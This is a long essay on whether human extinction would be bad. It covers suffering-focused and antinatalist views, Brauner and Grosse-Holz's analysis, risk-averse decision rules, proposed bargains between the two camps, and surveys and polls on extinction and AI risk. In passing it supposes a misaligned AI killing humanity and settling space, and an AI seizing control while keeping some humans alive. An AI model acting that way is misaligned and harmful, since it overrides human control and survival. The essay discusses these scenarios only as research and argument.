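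This view appeals partly to the imagination. One reader of the EA Forum post *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* rejects the case for extinction but sometimes pictures the worst-off being in the whole future calling back to the present for help. At those times, the reader is tempted to think that rescuing that one being is most of what matters.

### Animals and nature

There are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that 93 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms, or about 15 animals per person. If each of these animals' suffering weighs a fifteenth as much as an average person's happiness, their total suffering cancels out total human happiness.

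Other people worry about nature as a whole. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded by Les Knight, wants people to stop having children so that the rest of the living world can recover. The movement believes that humans are bound to destroy the biosphere, and Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* points out that leaving the planet to intelligent successors wouldn't help, since they might do the same. Many environmentalists who sound similar may want something less than extinction. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review of a book by the critic Adam Kirsch, notes that some of the thinkers Kirsch describes hope only for the collapse of present-day civilisation.

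Concern for animals and concern for nature can lead to opposite conclusions about human extinction. Insects and spiders outnumber people by somewhere between 100 million and 10 billion to one, and most small wild animals die young and painfully. If their lives are bad on the whole, then humans have reduced suffering by destroying habitats, and our extinction would let that suffering return. Knight would be glad to see the forests grow back, but someone who shares his horror at what people do to pigs might dread it because of the animals that would suffer there.

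### Pearce and the abolition of suffering

The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and every other sentient animal. In a passage that Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, he argues that a negative utilitarian would not welcome human extinction, although one might "naively suppose" otherwise. His reason is that only humans, enhanced humans or our superintelligent successors could ever end the cruelty in the rest of nature. If we died out tomorrow, he argues, animals would go on starving and eating each other for hundreds of millions of years.

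He adds that our successors might become responsible for the whole region of the universe they could affect. Until somebody knows the limits of that responsibility, he doesn't think it "ethically fruitful" to contemplate destroying civilisation.

Pearce and Bostrom both want posthumans, and both would stop a plague that threatened everyone. But in Bostrom's argument from astronomical waste, survival matters for the happy lives it makes possible, while in Pearce's argument here, it matters because of the suffering that only we could end. A strict negative utilitarian would consider a galaxy full of bliss no better than an empty one. Pearce's argument also depends on the prediction that people will end suffering rather than spread it. If they were going to take wild animals to many other planets and leave them to suffer there, a negative utilitarian would have good reason to want humanity to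 go extinct.

### Whether survival does more good than harm

Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine whether reducing extinction risk improves the long-term future. They mostly assume the total view and count distant welfare in full. On those assumptions, nearly all the expected value, good or bad, lies in futures where humans or their creations settle space.

One rough model assumes that humanity spreads more or less as it is now. It gives a positive result if animals are weighted by their number of neurons, and a negative one if they are weighted by the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth of a person's neurons counts for a millionth of a person on the first method and a thousandth on the second. Nobody knows which method is right, if either is, so the model settles very little.

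Brauner and Grosse-Holz's more hopeful argument is about what future agents will want. These agents might share the values we would hold after careful reflection, care about things that seem neutral to us, or want exactly what we consider bad. There are vastly more ways to be indifferent to our values than to hold their exact opposite, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect far more resources to go into deliberately creating happiness than misery. They also expect minds designed for happiness to produce much more happiness from the same resources than minds designed for work would produce in either happiness or misery. They conclude that settling space has negative expected value only on views that put relatively strong weight on avoiding bad things.

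Another species that evolved on Earth, aliens, or an artificial intelligence that had killed us could settle space if humans went extinct. Someone who expects humans to do more harm than good in space should probably expect worse from beings who share even fewer of her values.

The universe may also already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make what they call wild guesses about this:

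- There is a 20 per cent chance that the universe is already full of beings we would care about.
- If it is, a quarter of altruistic resources will go to helping them.
- Future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruism as on its opposite.

On these figures, they relieve about twice as much suffering as they deliberately create. If the last ratio were below 20 to 1, they would create more than they relieved. The estimate also omits new suffering that agents cause through indifference, although Brauner and Grosse-Holz say elsewhere that some of the most discussed s-risks are of this kind. It therefore shouldn't reassure anyone worried about digital workers.

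Brauner and Grosse-Holz's last consideration, which doesn't depend on space colonisation, is that efforts to prevent extinction have other benefits. A programme to prevent engineered plagues also makes it less likely that a plague kills half of humanity and leaves the survivors with worse values and a new arms race. Treaties against war make people more cooperative generally. They guess that the long-term benefit of averting catastrophes short of extinction is about half that of averting extinction.

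They conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk from causes other than AI seem "robustly positive" from many consequentialist perspectives. The most sceptical person they can imagine would find such efforts "somewhat unexciting or neutral". Even she should want to prevent extinction by a misaligned AI, because the AI would probably settle space too.

"Robustly" is too strong. Someone who thinks happiness can never make up for the worst torture won't be much reassured that happy minds will greatly outnumber tortured ones. Indifference can cause great suffering even without sadism. It has already produced factory farms, which people in 1800 could hardly have imagined, and we may be equally blind to the next such practice. It is also only a guess that humans would treat other beings better than the aliens they displaced would have. These doubts don't show that the future will be bad, and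 the hopeful argument is still reasonable for people who weigh happiness and suffering about equally. For people who give suffering more weight, the case for reducing extinction risk rests mostly on the other good that safety work does, which would give them no reason to press a button that only reduced the risk.

### Whether survivors could stop later

If we don't know whether humanity should spread through space, it seems wise to survive and let better-informed people decide. They could still choose not to go, whereas extinction would take away the choice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this option value and think it is real but small.

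The decision whether to expand into space would have to fall to people with good values and a better understanding of the universe, who were willing to resist strong economic pressure to expand and had enough control to stop every group of would-be settlers. Such people would probably have settled space fairly well anyway. The futures with the most suffering are likely to be those controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option not to expand.

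The table gives the made-up values that Brauner and Grosse-Holz use to illustrate this. Each of the four cases is equally likely.

| The moral view we would accept on reflection | Indifferent agents settle space | Good agents settle space | Good agents who can decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 | 0 |
| Creating happiness matters too | −5 | 100 | 100 |

Without the option, the expected value is (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) ÷ 4, or −3.75. With it, the −10 becomes 0 and the expected value rises to −1.25. The option is worth 2.5, but it does not remove the possible loss of 100.

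Leaving the decision to future people is more valuable if you trust them but aren't sure whether suffering should come first, because they may be able to work that out. It doesn't help if you worry that they won't care.

The same difficulty would affect a later decision to end the species. In *A good exit*, Handfield expects impartial reasons to favour ending it eventually. But the last few generations will have attachments and projects that give them reasons to carry on, so he expects a difficult and possibly tragic conflict. They may well decide to continue even if they believe that, impartially, they should stop.

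### Avoiding the worst case

Ordinary caution about risk can provide an argument for extinction, even for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and expects a good future. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it*, points out that most people would consider it acceptable to choose 30 years of good life for certain over a coin toss between 100 years and none, even though the toss averages 50 years.

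A cautious decision rule can allow for this by giving more weight to bad outcomes. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024) uses the example of a rule that squares the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. The coin toss is then worth 0.5² × 100, or 25 years, which is less than 30.

Pettigrew imagines a long happy future with a chance of one in 100,000 and an equally long miserable one with a chance of one in 10 million. If the happiness in one is as great as the misery in the other, the happy future counts for 100 times as much in the ordinary calculation. With squaring, the happy future's weight falls to one in 10 billion. The miserable future's weight is one minus the square of the chance of avoiding it, or about two in 10 million. The miserable future then counts for 2,000 times as much as the happy one, so on this calculation it is better to raise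 the chance of extinction slightly than to lower it. Pettigrew doesn't recommend doing so. He expects many people to treat the result as a reason to reject longtermist assumptions about value, but he stays neutral himself.

To justify such caution on behalf of the whole future, Pettigrew suggests that we should adopt the attitudes to risk of the people our choice affects, giving extra weight to the cautious ones. For example, a lead hiker in bad weather who can't consult the others on the rope should turn back if some of them would probably want to. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this intuition is more naturally explained by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. Such a duty would also explain why nobody minds if you give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even if you don't know how she feels about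 gambling.

They also argue that the rule fails when our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a woman could have a child in her twenties who would be cautious about risk and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or she could wait until her thirties and have a different child, who would be bold and certain to have a merely satisfactory life. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the bold child's favours not waiting, so under the rule, whichever child she has, she should have had the other. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen objects that no known principle for combining people's interests both gives acceptable results when the population can vary and fits a plausible ideal of respect for their attitudes to risk.

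Even a very cautious person would do better to work directly against tyranny or factory farming than to hasten extinction. If that work reduces the chance of a miserable future by the same amount, it makes better futures more likely instead of extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that hastening extinction would probably require something like a great war, which could fail to kill everyone and leave a worse world behind. Knight himself expects to fail, because voluntary extinction would require everyone to take part and nobody to conceive by accident.

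Caution about risk can also undermine Pearce's reason for staying around. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine that civilisations on two planets, ours and another, will both turn into utopias worth 100 each, with a probability of 70 per cent, or into dystopias worth −100 each. Under the cautious rule, which squares the probability of the better outcome, the gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. If humanity waits, there is an even chance that it will become able to prevent civilisation on the other planet before ending its own. Yet under the rule, dying out at once is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5. Someone who wants to prevent great suffering would have a reason to wait. I count this against the rule, since waiting only adds a chance to avoid a gamble that the rule itself rates as not worth taking.

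### Why most of them oppose violence

In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Truthdig describes him as an efilist, a member of a group that would press a button to end all life if one existed. There are perhaps a few hundred efilists. Benatar and most other antinatalists reject violence and want to persuade people not to have children.

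An antinatalist can consistently oppose both starting lives and ending them. Benatar distinguishes between a life worth starting and a life worth continuing, and once people exist, they have plans and attachments that death would destroy. Negative utilitarians can't rely so directly on a right not to be killed, and Truthdig argues that their theory implies that they should destroy the world. But they do count the terror and pain that an attempt would cause its victims, and the survivors if it failed.

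They also need other people's help. A small movement that wants better treatment of farmed animals or digital minds has to win over people who love life, and it will fail if they suspect it of plotting to kill them. One contributor to the EA Forum discussion argues that an impartial concern for suffering supports strong rules of thumb favouring cooperation and nonviolence. Another points out that most suffering-focused people in the effective altruism movement don't endorse bringing about extinction.

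Many of them also think they might be wrong. One contributor, asked about a button that would painlessly end all life in the universe, cited "epistemic humility" for not pressing it and would first consult as many philosophers as possible. The same person might press it if only a few like-minded people existed and it was reasonably certain to work. Another person, a self-described fairly devoted antinatalist, asks "if not we, then who would take care of it?" about the suffering of other animals, and for that reason rejects any obligation to end humanity.

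Apart from the right to life, most of these reasons are practical and would weaken if someone had a certain and painless method. Nobody has one, and the practical reasons are strong.

### What the two sides could trade

Suffering-focused people who refuse to cause extinction must still decide whether to help prevent it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote Lukas Gloor, who says that for people who mainly want to avoid bad outcomes, efforts to reduce extinction risks other than AI alignment are unpromising, and some may be harmful. Brian Tomasik, an influential writer on reducing suffering, once thought such efforts might be good because most catastrophes would cause chaos rather than extinction. He has become less hopeful, partly because an engineered disease could well kill everyone, and he no longer supports work on existential risks other than AI.

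That leaves AI as the most obvious place to cooperate. Another is preventing wars and arms races, which threaten survival and could also lead to futures full of suffering. Suppose each side has $10 million. If the survival side spends its money on a refuge that it values at 10 and the suffering-focused side values at −10, and the suffering-focused side spends its money on a campaign that stops the refuge, neither side gains anything. If both instead fund work on preventing war, which each side values at 6 for every $10 million, each gains 12. The survival side gives up its preferred project, and the suffering-focused side accepts a somewhat higher chance that humanity will spread.

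Brauner and Grosse-Holz propose a division of labour that would require smaller concessions from both sides. Longtermists as a group would fund work on survival and work on the quality of the future, such as extending moral concern to more beings. People with suffering-focused views would mostly choose the second kind of work, and would not campaign against efforts to prevent extinction even where they think those efforts do harm. People who prioritise survival would give up some of the money they could have spent on preventing extinction.

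Similar bargains are possible over nature. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that something like Pearce's programme could satisfy both conservationists and people who want to end wild animals' suffering, since conservationists want ecosystems to last but don't want animals to suffer. Conservationists would have to accept a great deal of human interference, and people focused on suffering would have to accept that wild animals remain, though with much less pain.

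A refuge that only kept the species going would be harder to agree on, because the suffering-focused side would gain almost nothing from it directly. The survival side would have to offer something in return, such as support for a ban on creating digital minds that can suffer.

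## What surveys show about agreement

Few people are transhumanists, successionists or antinatalists, so whether preventing extinction is common ground depends largely on what everyone else thinks. People who think extinction would be bad may not think it much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors, or want preventing it to take priority over health care or education. Surveys have asked about all three views, and the answers differ a good deal.

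### Whether extinction would be bad

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States for *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. In their first study, 143 of 183 Americans (78 per cent) called human extinction "bad" rather than "not bad", the only two options. Participants also felt strongly that extinction needs to be prevented, averaging 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7.

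Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, added a third answer, "neither good nor bad". Across two American samples (185 and 251 people) and a Chinese sample (143 people), 66 to 70 per cent said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 21 to 27 per cent chose "neither", and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good.

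A few of those who answered "good" may have been joking, but the share is still far larger than the tiny efilist movement would suggest. The "neither" answers are harder to interpret. Narveson could have given that answer about a world where everyone freely stops having children. But most participants pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and involved great suffering, which nearly all philosophers would call bad. Some who chose "neither" may have imagined something gentler.

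The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying, which suggests that many of them care about more than the deaths. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, reports a study in which people preferred a smaller human population that lasts longer, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. That preference fits Frick's view that humanity is worth conserving better than it fits the total view, on which the two are equally good if they contain the same amount of happiness.

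People also think extinction would be worse when they expect a better future. In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, the correlation between the two was fairly strong, at 0.51. On average, participants expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

### Whether it would be uniquely bad

To test whether people see a special loss in extinction, Schubert and colleagues adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Their three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. They lowered Parfit's 99 per cent to 80 to make recovery more believable, and left out nuclear war and the word "peace", which might have influenced the answers.

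Participants ranked the outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers assigned 1,251 British participants at random to five versions of the question, so differences between the groups should come from the wording. One version was plain. In another, the victims were zebras, because the researchers expected people to feel less strongly about the individual animals. In a third, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. A fourth added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including the chance that survivors would recover. In the last, any humanity that survived would have a very long future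 without war, crime or sadness. The researchers then repeated all five versions with 855 Americans, and the plain and very good future versions with two smaller groups.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | – | – |
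| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Each percentage is the share of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. In the two public samples, every increase over the plain question is larger than chance would easily explain, except the one for sterility in the United States.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. This is plausible, since many answers changed when the scenario involved no deaths or mentioned the future. But participants may also have taken the reminder about the future as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, and even then only half of the British group gave that answer.

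In the version of the question with a very good future, that future was happy as well as long, and humanity was guaranteed to recover after losing 80 per cent of its people. The plain question included no guarantee of recovery, so someone who doubted that the survivors could rebuild would have had good reason to see little difference between the two catastrophes.

The test also sets a high bar for "uniquely bad". Suppose the death of everyone alive counts as a loss of 100. Killing 80 per cent of people is then a loss of 80, and killing the rest adds 20. If someone thinks the end of humanity adds a further loss of 50, the second difference is 70, which is still less than 80. She thinks the end of humanity is as bad as killing half the world, even apart from the deaths it involves, yet the test counts her among those who don't find extinction uniquely bad. To pass, she would have to put the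 further loss above 60. So the low figures for the plain question show that most people don't share Parfit's view that the second difference is greater, but not that most people hold an equivalence view.

The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including 34 of the 99 Oxford students who read the plain question. Counting these people lowers the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 37 to 24 per cent among those students, and from 23 to 19 per cent among the British public.

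People already working against existential risk answered very differently. The researchers found 71 of them through the effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, and 24 of the 28 who answered the second part of the plain question judged extinction uniquely bad. This belief may lead people into the field, or they may learn it there. Either way, someone in the field who relies on colleagues to judge what is obvious will overestimate how many outsiders agree.

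People who scored higher on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more reflection might lead more people to this view. This is possible, but people who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways, and the study didn't ask the same people again after they had thought about it.

### Whether preventing it should come first

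Coleman and colleagues asked how extinction compares with other public concerns in five studies with 2,147 people (a 2023 preprint described six studies with 2,541). In the American sample of 185, 92 per cent thought humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk of extinction. The median participant guessed that the world spends 2 per cent of its income on reducing it and thought it should spend 11 per cent. Sixty-three per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society.

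That majority didn't survive a direct comparison. In the sample of 251 Americans, participants ranked eight issues from 1, the most important, to 8.

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving health care | 2.6 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.8 |
| Improving education | 3.5 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.2 |
| Improving law and order | 5.1 |
| Reducing the risk of human extinction | 5.3 |
| Improving transport | 5.9 |
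| Reducing the risk of car crashes | 6.7 |

Participants disagreed more about extinction than about anything else on the list. The standard deviation of its ranks, which measures how far answers lie from the average, was 2.7, while random ranking would give 2.3. Many must therefore have put it near the top and many others near the bottom, so "sixth out of eight" describes few of their answers well.

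They ranked it low even though they thought extinction was a real possibility. The median American estimated a 5 per cent chance of extinction this century, and the median Chinese participant 15 per cent. But when asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the very highest priority, the median answers were 30 and 40 per cent. In the American sample, 71 per cent set the required chance above their own estimate. Since 63 per cent of the same sample had agreed that preventing extinction should already be the very highest priority, at least a third of them must have given both answers. It is easy to agree that a worthy goal should come first when the question doesn't require ranking other goals below it.

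Someone who counts only people now alive can reasonably rank health care above preventing extinction, especially if she thinks doctors know how to save lives and nobody quite knows how to prevent extinction. Coleman and colleagues use expected value as their benchmark. By that measure, a 5 per cent chance that eight billion people die this century comes to 400 million expected deaths, or four million a year, while about 62 million people already die each year. Many experts would give extinction top priority at much lower odds, but their ranking depends mostly on counting people who don't exist yet. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't closely examine how much participants favoured people now alive.

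Researchers tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, 1,000 Americans said how likely the death of everyone in the world would have to be for preventing it to deserve the very highest priority. Half had first answered the same question about a city of a million people. Their median threshold for the world was 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But when participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care and homelessness, extinction received about the same weight in both groups.

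The second experiment had 568 American participants, some of whom received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most of those trained could apply it to practice problems, but the training didn't change their priorities or their threshold. It lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent, so more of them thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority.

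Coleman and colleagues' own figures give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Both experiments used a scale from −3, strongly favouring the other issue, to +3, strongly favouring extinction prevention. Participants who received no intervention averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, a similar survey two months later, so the average moved from favouring extinction prevention to favouring the other issue. Both groups had just considered a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, but the second had also just estimated how likely extinction was. The order of the questions may explain the difference, or the two groups may simply have differed.

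### Polls on extinction from artificial intelligence

Most large polls about extinction concern AI. Several have asked whether people agree with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

The AI Policy Institute's *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI* reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in July 2023. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and the polling firm YouGov carried out the survey. That October, Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults in each of nine countries for the British government. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports agreement ranging from 40 per cent in Germany to 56 per cent in South Korea, though its summary quotes the statement without the words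 "from AI".

Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, found that about 40 per cent of 273 students agreed. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and found that nearly everyone agreed.

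| Poll | People asked | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,001 US voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | About 1,100 adults in each of nine countries | October 2023 | 40–56% |
| Hirabayashi and colleagues | 273 Harvard undergraduates | April 2024 | About 40% |
| Kestin and Soares, before the talk | 89 people in the audience | March 2026 | 93% |
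| Kestin and Soares, after the talk | The same 89 people | March 2026 | 96% |

Harvard students appear less worried than ordinary Americans in the table, but differences between the surveys could explain much of that gap. Surveys of Americans also differ from one another. The United States was one of Deltapoll's nine countries, so no more than 56 per cent of American adults agreed in October 2023, compared with 70 per cent of voters three months earlier. Public opinion probably didn't fall that far in three months. Much of the difference probably comes from who answered, what other questions they saw and what answers they could choose.

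Low agreement also doesn't mean that most people disagree. No more than 13 per cent disagreed in any of the nine countries, so at least 47 per cent of Germans took neither side. The Harvard students could also choose a neutral answer. Computer science students were overrepresented among them, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree, so a representative group might have agreed slightly less. When the students described their biggest concerns about AI in their own words, 44 answers were about jobs and nine were about extinction.

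The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, so the survey can't show how opinion among Harvard students has changed since 2024. Kestin, who moderated the talk, and Soares, who gave it, acknowledge the self-selection but also suggest that advances in AI may have made people more concerned. Their survey can't separate the two effects. The rise from 93 to 96 per cent is a net change of two people, though the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Some respondents may have felt they ought to sound more worried after hearing Soares speak.

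### What a "global priority" question measures

The statement calls AI risk *a* priority, so someone can agree with it and still rank many other things higher. It doesn't mention cost or name any rival priority that would lose money or attention. Someone who agrees may be thinking of her own children, people in the year 3000, or both, so we can't infer from her agreement whether she holds an equivalence view or a further-loss view.

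Disagreement is just as ambiguous. A person who thinks extinction would be the worst possible thing should still reject the statement if she thinks AI could never cause it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects people to manage the risks as AI develops, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently.

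This is some evidence that experts who argue about AI share the aim of human survival. But speakers left more than 40 per cent of their value judgments unstated, and the models filled them in by assuming that each argument was meant to be coherent. A guest who privately wouldn't mind machines replacing humans could therefore appear to share that aim.

Questions about voters' main concerns come closer to measuring priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on *The Argument*'s poll of 3,008 registered American voters. In that poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. About 2 per cent thought it likely and listed AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected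 extinction seem hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

The headline's "don't care" is unfair to them, because some may think that politicians can do nothing about AI, and others may have more urgent worries, such as paying rent. The word "likely" may also mean less to people answering a poll than it would in a forecast. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent of 20,810 American adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

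### Successors and better futures

Polls provide much less evidence about what people would want humanity to survive for. The nearest evidence on artificial successors comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults. The institute, which campaigns against the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, reports that people rated replacement and extinction among the strongest reasons for not developing it. Only 5 per cent wanted development to go as fast as possible, and 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

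This makes it unlikely that successionism has wide support. But people can reject replacement because they expect machines to kill them, because they think machines would feel nothing, or because they want the human species to continue. The published ratings don't separate these objections. A survey could separate them by asking whether it would be a loss if conscious, happy machines took over after the last humans had freely chosen not to have children.

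None of these surveys included questions about becoming posthuman or settling the galaxy either. The very good future in Schubert and colleagues comes closest to what transhumanists hope for, but in it humans simply live in peace without depression. Someone could value that enormously and have no interest in uploading her mind or filling a supercluster with people. The result shows that a good future gives many people an additional reason to regret extinction, but not that they want the future Bostrom describes or would make sacrifices to reach it.

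### A debate among people who already care

A much more committed group took part in the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* in March 2025. Readers marked on a scale how far they agreed that, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of extinction than to increase the value of futures in which we survive. "On the margin" meant where the next undecided funder or talented person would do the most good.

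Of 21 commenters near the top of the *Discussion Thread* whose votes were shown, 15 disagreed and six agreed. They aren't a representative sample even of the Forum's readers, since they chose to vote and then to write about it. Several said that the future might contain more suffering than happiness, so survival alone wasn't worth much. One thought that humans will die out eventually anyway and saw no great loss if it happened in 500 years instead of 600. Another said that people already have reason to worry about extinction, while few are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future, which is a reason to spend the next dollar on the latter even if extinction would be terrible.

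But several participants doubted that anyone knows how to improve the distant future. One thought that more moral outlooks recommend preventing extinction than any other goal, and worried that a vision of the future we find attractive now might look bad in a century. Another leaned towards wanting a large and flourishing future, but expected far more people to support preventing extinction than pursuing it, because most people aren't very ambitious about spreading flourishing through the universe.

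The wording also meant that two people who wanted the same work on AI could vote on opposite sides. A footnote defined "our" extinction as the end of intelligent life that began on Earth, so an AI that killed every human and carried on might not count. One participant ignored the footnote because it was so far from the ordinary meaning, and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Another thought the danger from AI deserved the most attention, but voted against the statement partly because he accepted that most of that danger fell outside the definition.

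### Which agreement is documented

The surveys show agreement that extinction would be bad and that society should do more to prevent it, but not that it would be uniquely bad. Most members of the public called it uniquely bad only when told the future would be wonderful, while the people who work on existential risk did so without prompting. When respondents considered preventing extinction on its own, a majority said it should come first, but when they had to rank it, it came sixth out of eight.

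Even the best-supported of these claims rests on narrow evidence. The figures for how many people think extinction would be bad come from online surveys of a few hundred people in the United States and China. None of the surveys covered India, Nigeria or Brazil, where religion, poverty and the number of young children in a family might affect what people think the end of humanity would mean.

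## How to describe the purpose of existential risk work

People who work on existential risk can't assume that outsiders share their reasons for it. In surveys, most people said extinction would be bad, but few found it uniquely bad unless researchers told them the future would be wonderful. So a foundation that wants to stop engineered plagues has to decide whether to describe its purpose as preventing deaths, preventing human extinction, or protecting humanity's long-term potential. Each purpose would justify work on plagues, but they differ in what else they would justify and in who could honestly agree with them.

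### Three descriptions of the same work

Keeping people from being killed is the easiest purpose to explain. It covers plagues, wars and dangerous AI, as well as malaria and car crashes, and it doesn't treat extinction as special. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance this century of a nuclear war that would kill five billion people and leave survivors who recover, and a 3 per cent chance of a plague that would kill all eight billion. The war accounts for two billion expected deaths and the plague for 240 million. If both are equally easy to prevent, someone with this purpose should give preventing the war about eight times as much weight. They would also have little reason to build a refuge for a few thousand people, and no reason to resist a permanent tyranny that killed nobody.

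Someone who wants to prevent human extinction may put the plague first and has good reason to build the refuge. But a tyranny that fed and guarded its subjects forever would meet her goal, as would an outcome described in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), in which an AI takes control of the world but keeps some humans alive, as people have done with giant pandas. She would also have to decide whether humans would count as extinct if they gradually turned themselves into posthumans.

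The goal of protecting humanity's potential rules out both the tyranny and the panda reserve. It supports work on who controls powerful AI, how nations divide up space and what legal rights digital minds should have. But by itself, the goal gives no weight to a disaster from which humanity fully recovers, even if billions die.

This purpose also has two versions, which can lead to opposite actions. Forethought, a research group where the philosopher William MacAskill works, gives the example of a world where small terrorist groups can make weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If survival without the world government would be worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 0.99 × 100,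 or 99, and accepting it has an expected value of 95.

Anyone who wants only to prevent extinction should accept the government. Bostrom's maxipok rule also favours it, because losing a twentieth of the future's value isn't the drastic loss that his definition of existential risk requires. Someone who wants the future to be as good as possible should reject it. Someone who counts only people alive today would weigh 80 million expected deaths against the harm of living under that government.

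The table shows how far people with six different positions could accept each purpose. The successionists in it value conscious minds of any kind equally.

| Position | Keep people from being killed | Prevent human extinction | Protect humanity's long-term potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-view transhumanists | Yes, as a small part of what matters | Yes, if becoming posthuman doesn't count as extinction | Yes, this is their main aim |
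| Sceptics of far-future aims | Yes | Yes, when the danger is near | No, though many would resist a permanent tyranny |
| Advocates of speed for the living | Yes, including from ageing | Yes, but they would accept some risk for a cure | As a lesser aim, if at all |
| Successionists | Yes, unless the deaths make way for better minds | Only until machines can maintain themselves | Yes, if artificial minds can fulfil it |
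| Equivalence theorists | Yes, along with preventing suffering | Yes, if it involves suffering or early death | Only to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway |
| Suffering-focused people | Mostly, for the living and with their cooperation | Divided | Only if it means avoiding futures full of suffering |

The first column has the widest support, and some people who reject the third have no reservations about the first. Barak, for example, says his criticisms of longtermism don't apply to near-term dangers. But a foundation can't decide whether to build the refuge just by knowing that keeping people alive has wide support.

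### The case for talking about death

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander prefers to describe existential risk to people who aren't philosophers as a threat to their own lives. He would rather tell anyone under about fifty that badly designed AI might kill them and everyone they know, and he objects to introducing AI risk by asking people whether their descendants in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do. The same applies to pandemics and nuclear war, since most projects in these areas aim to prevent disasters in the next few decades.

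Alexander thinks this leads to a better argument. Listeners can ask whether the danger is real without first settling what they owe to people who don't exist. They are also less likely to accuse the speaker of ignoring people suffering today. He makes an exception for philosophers whose real motive is longtermism, and thinks they should say so.

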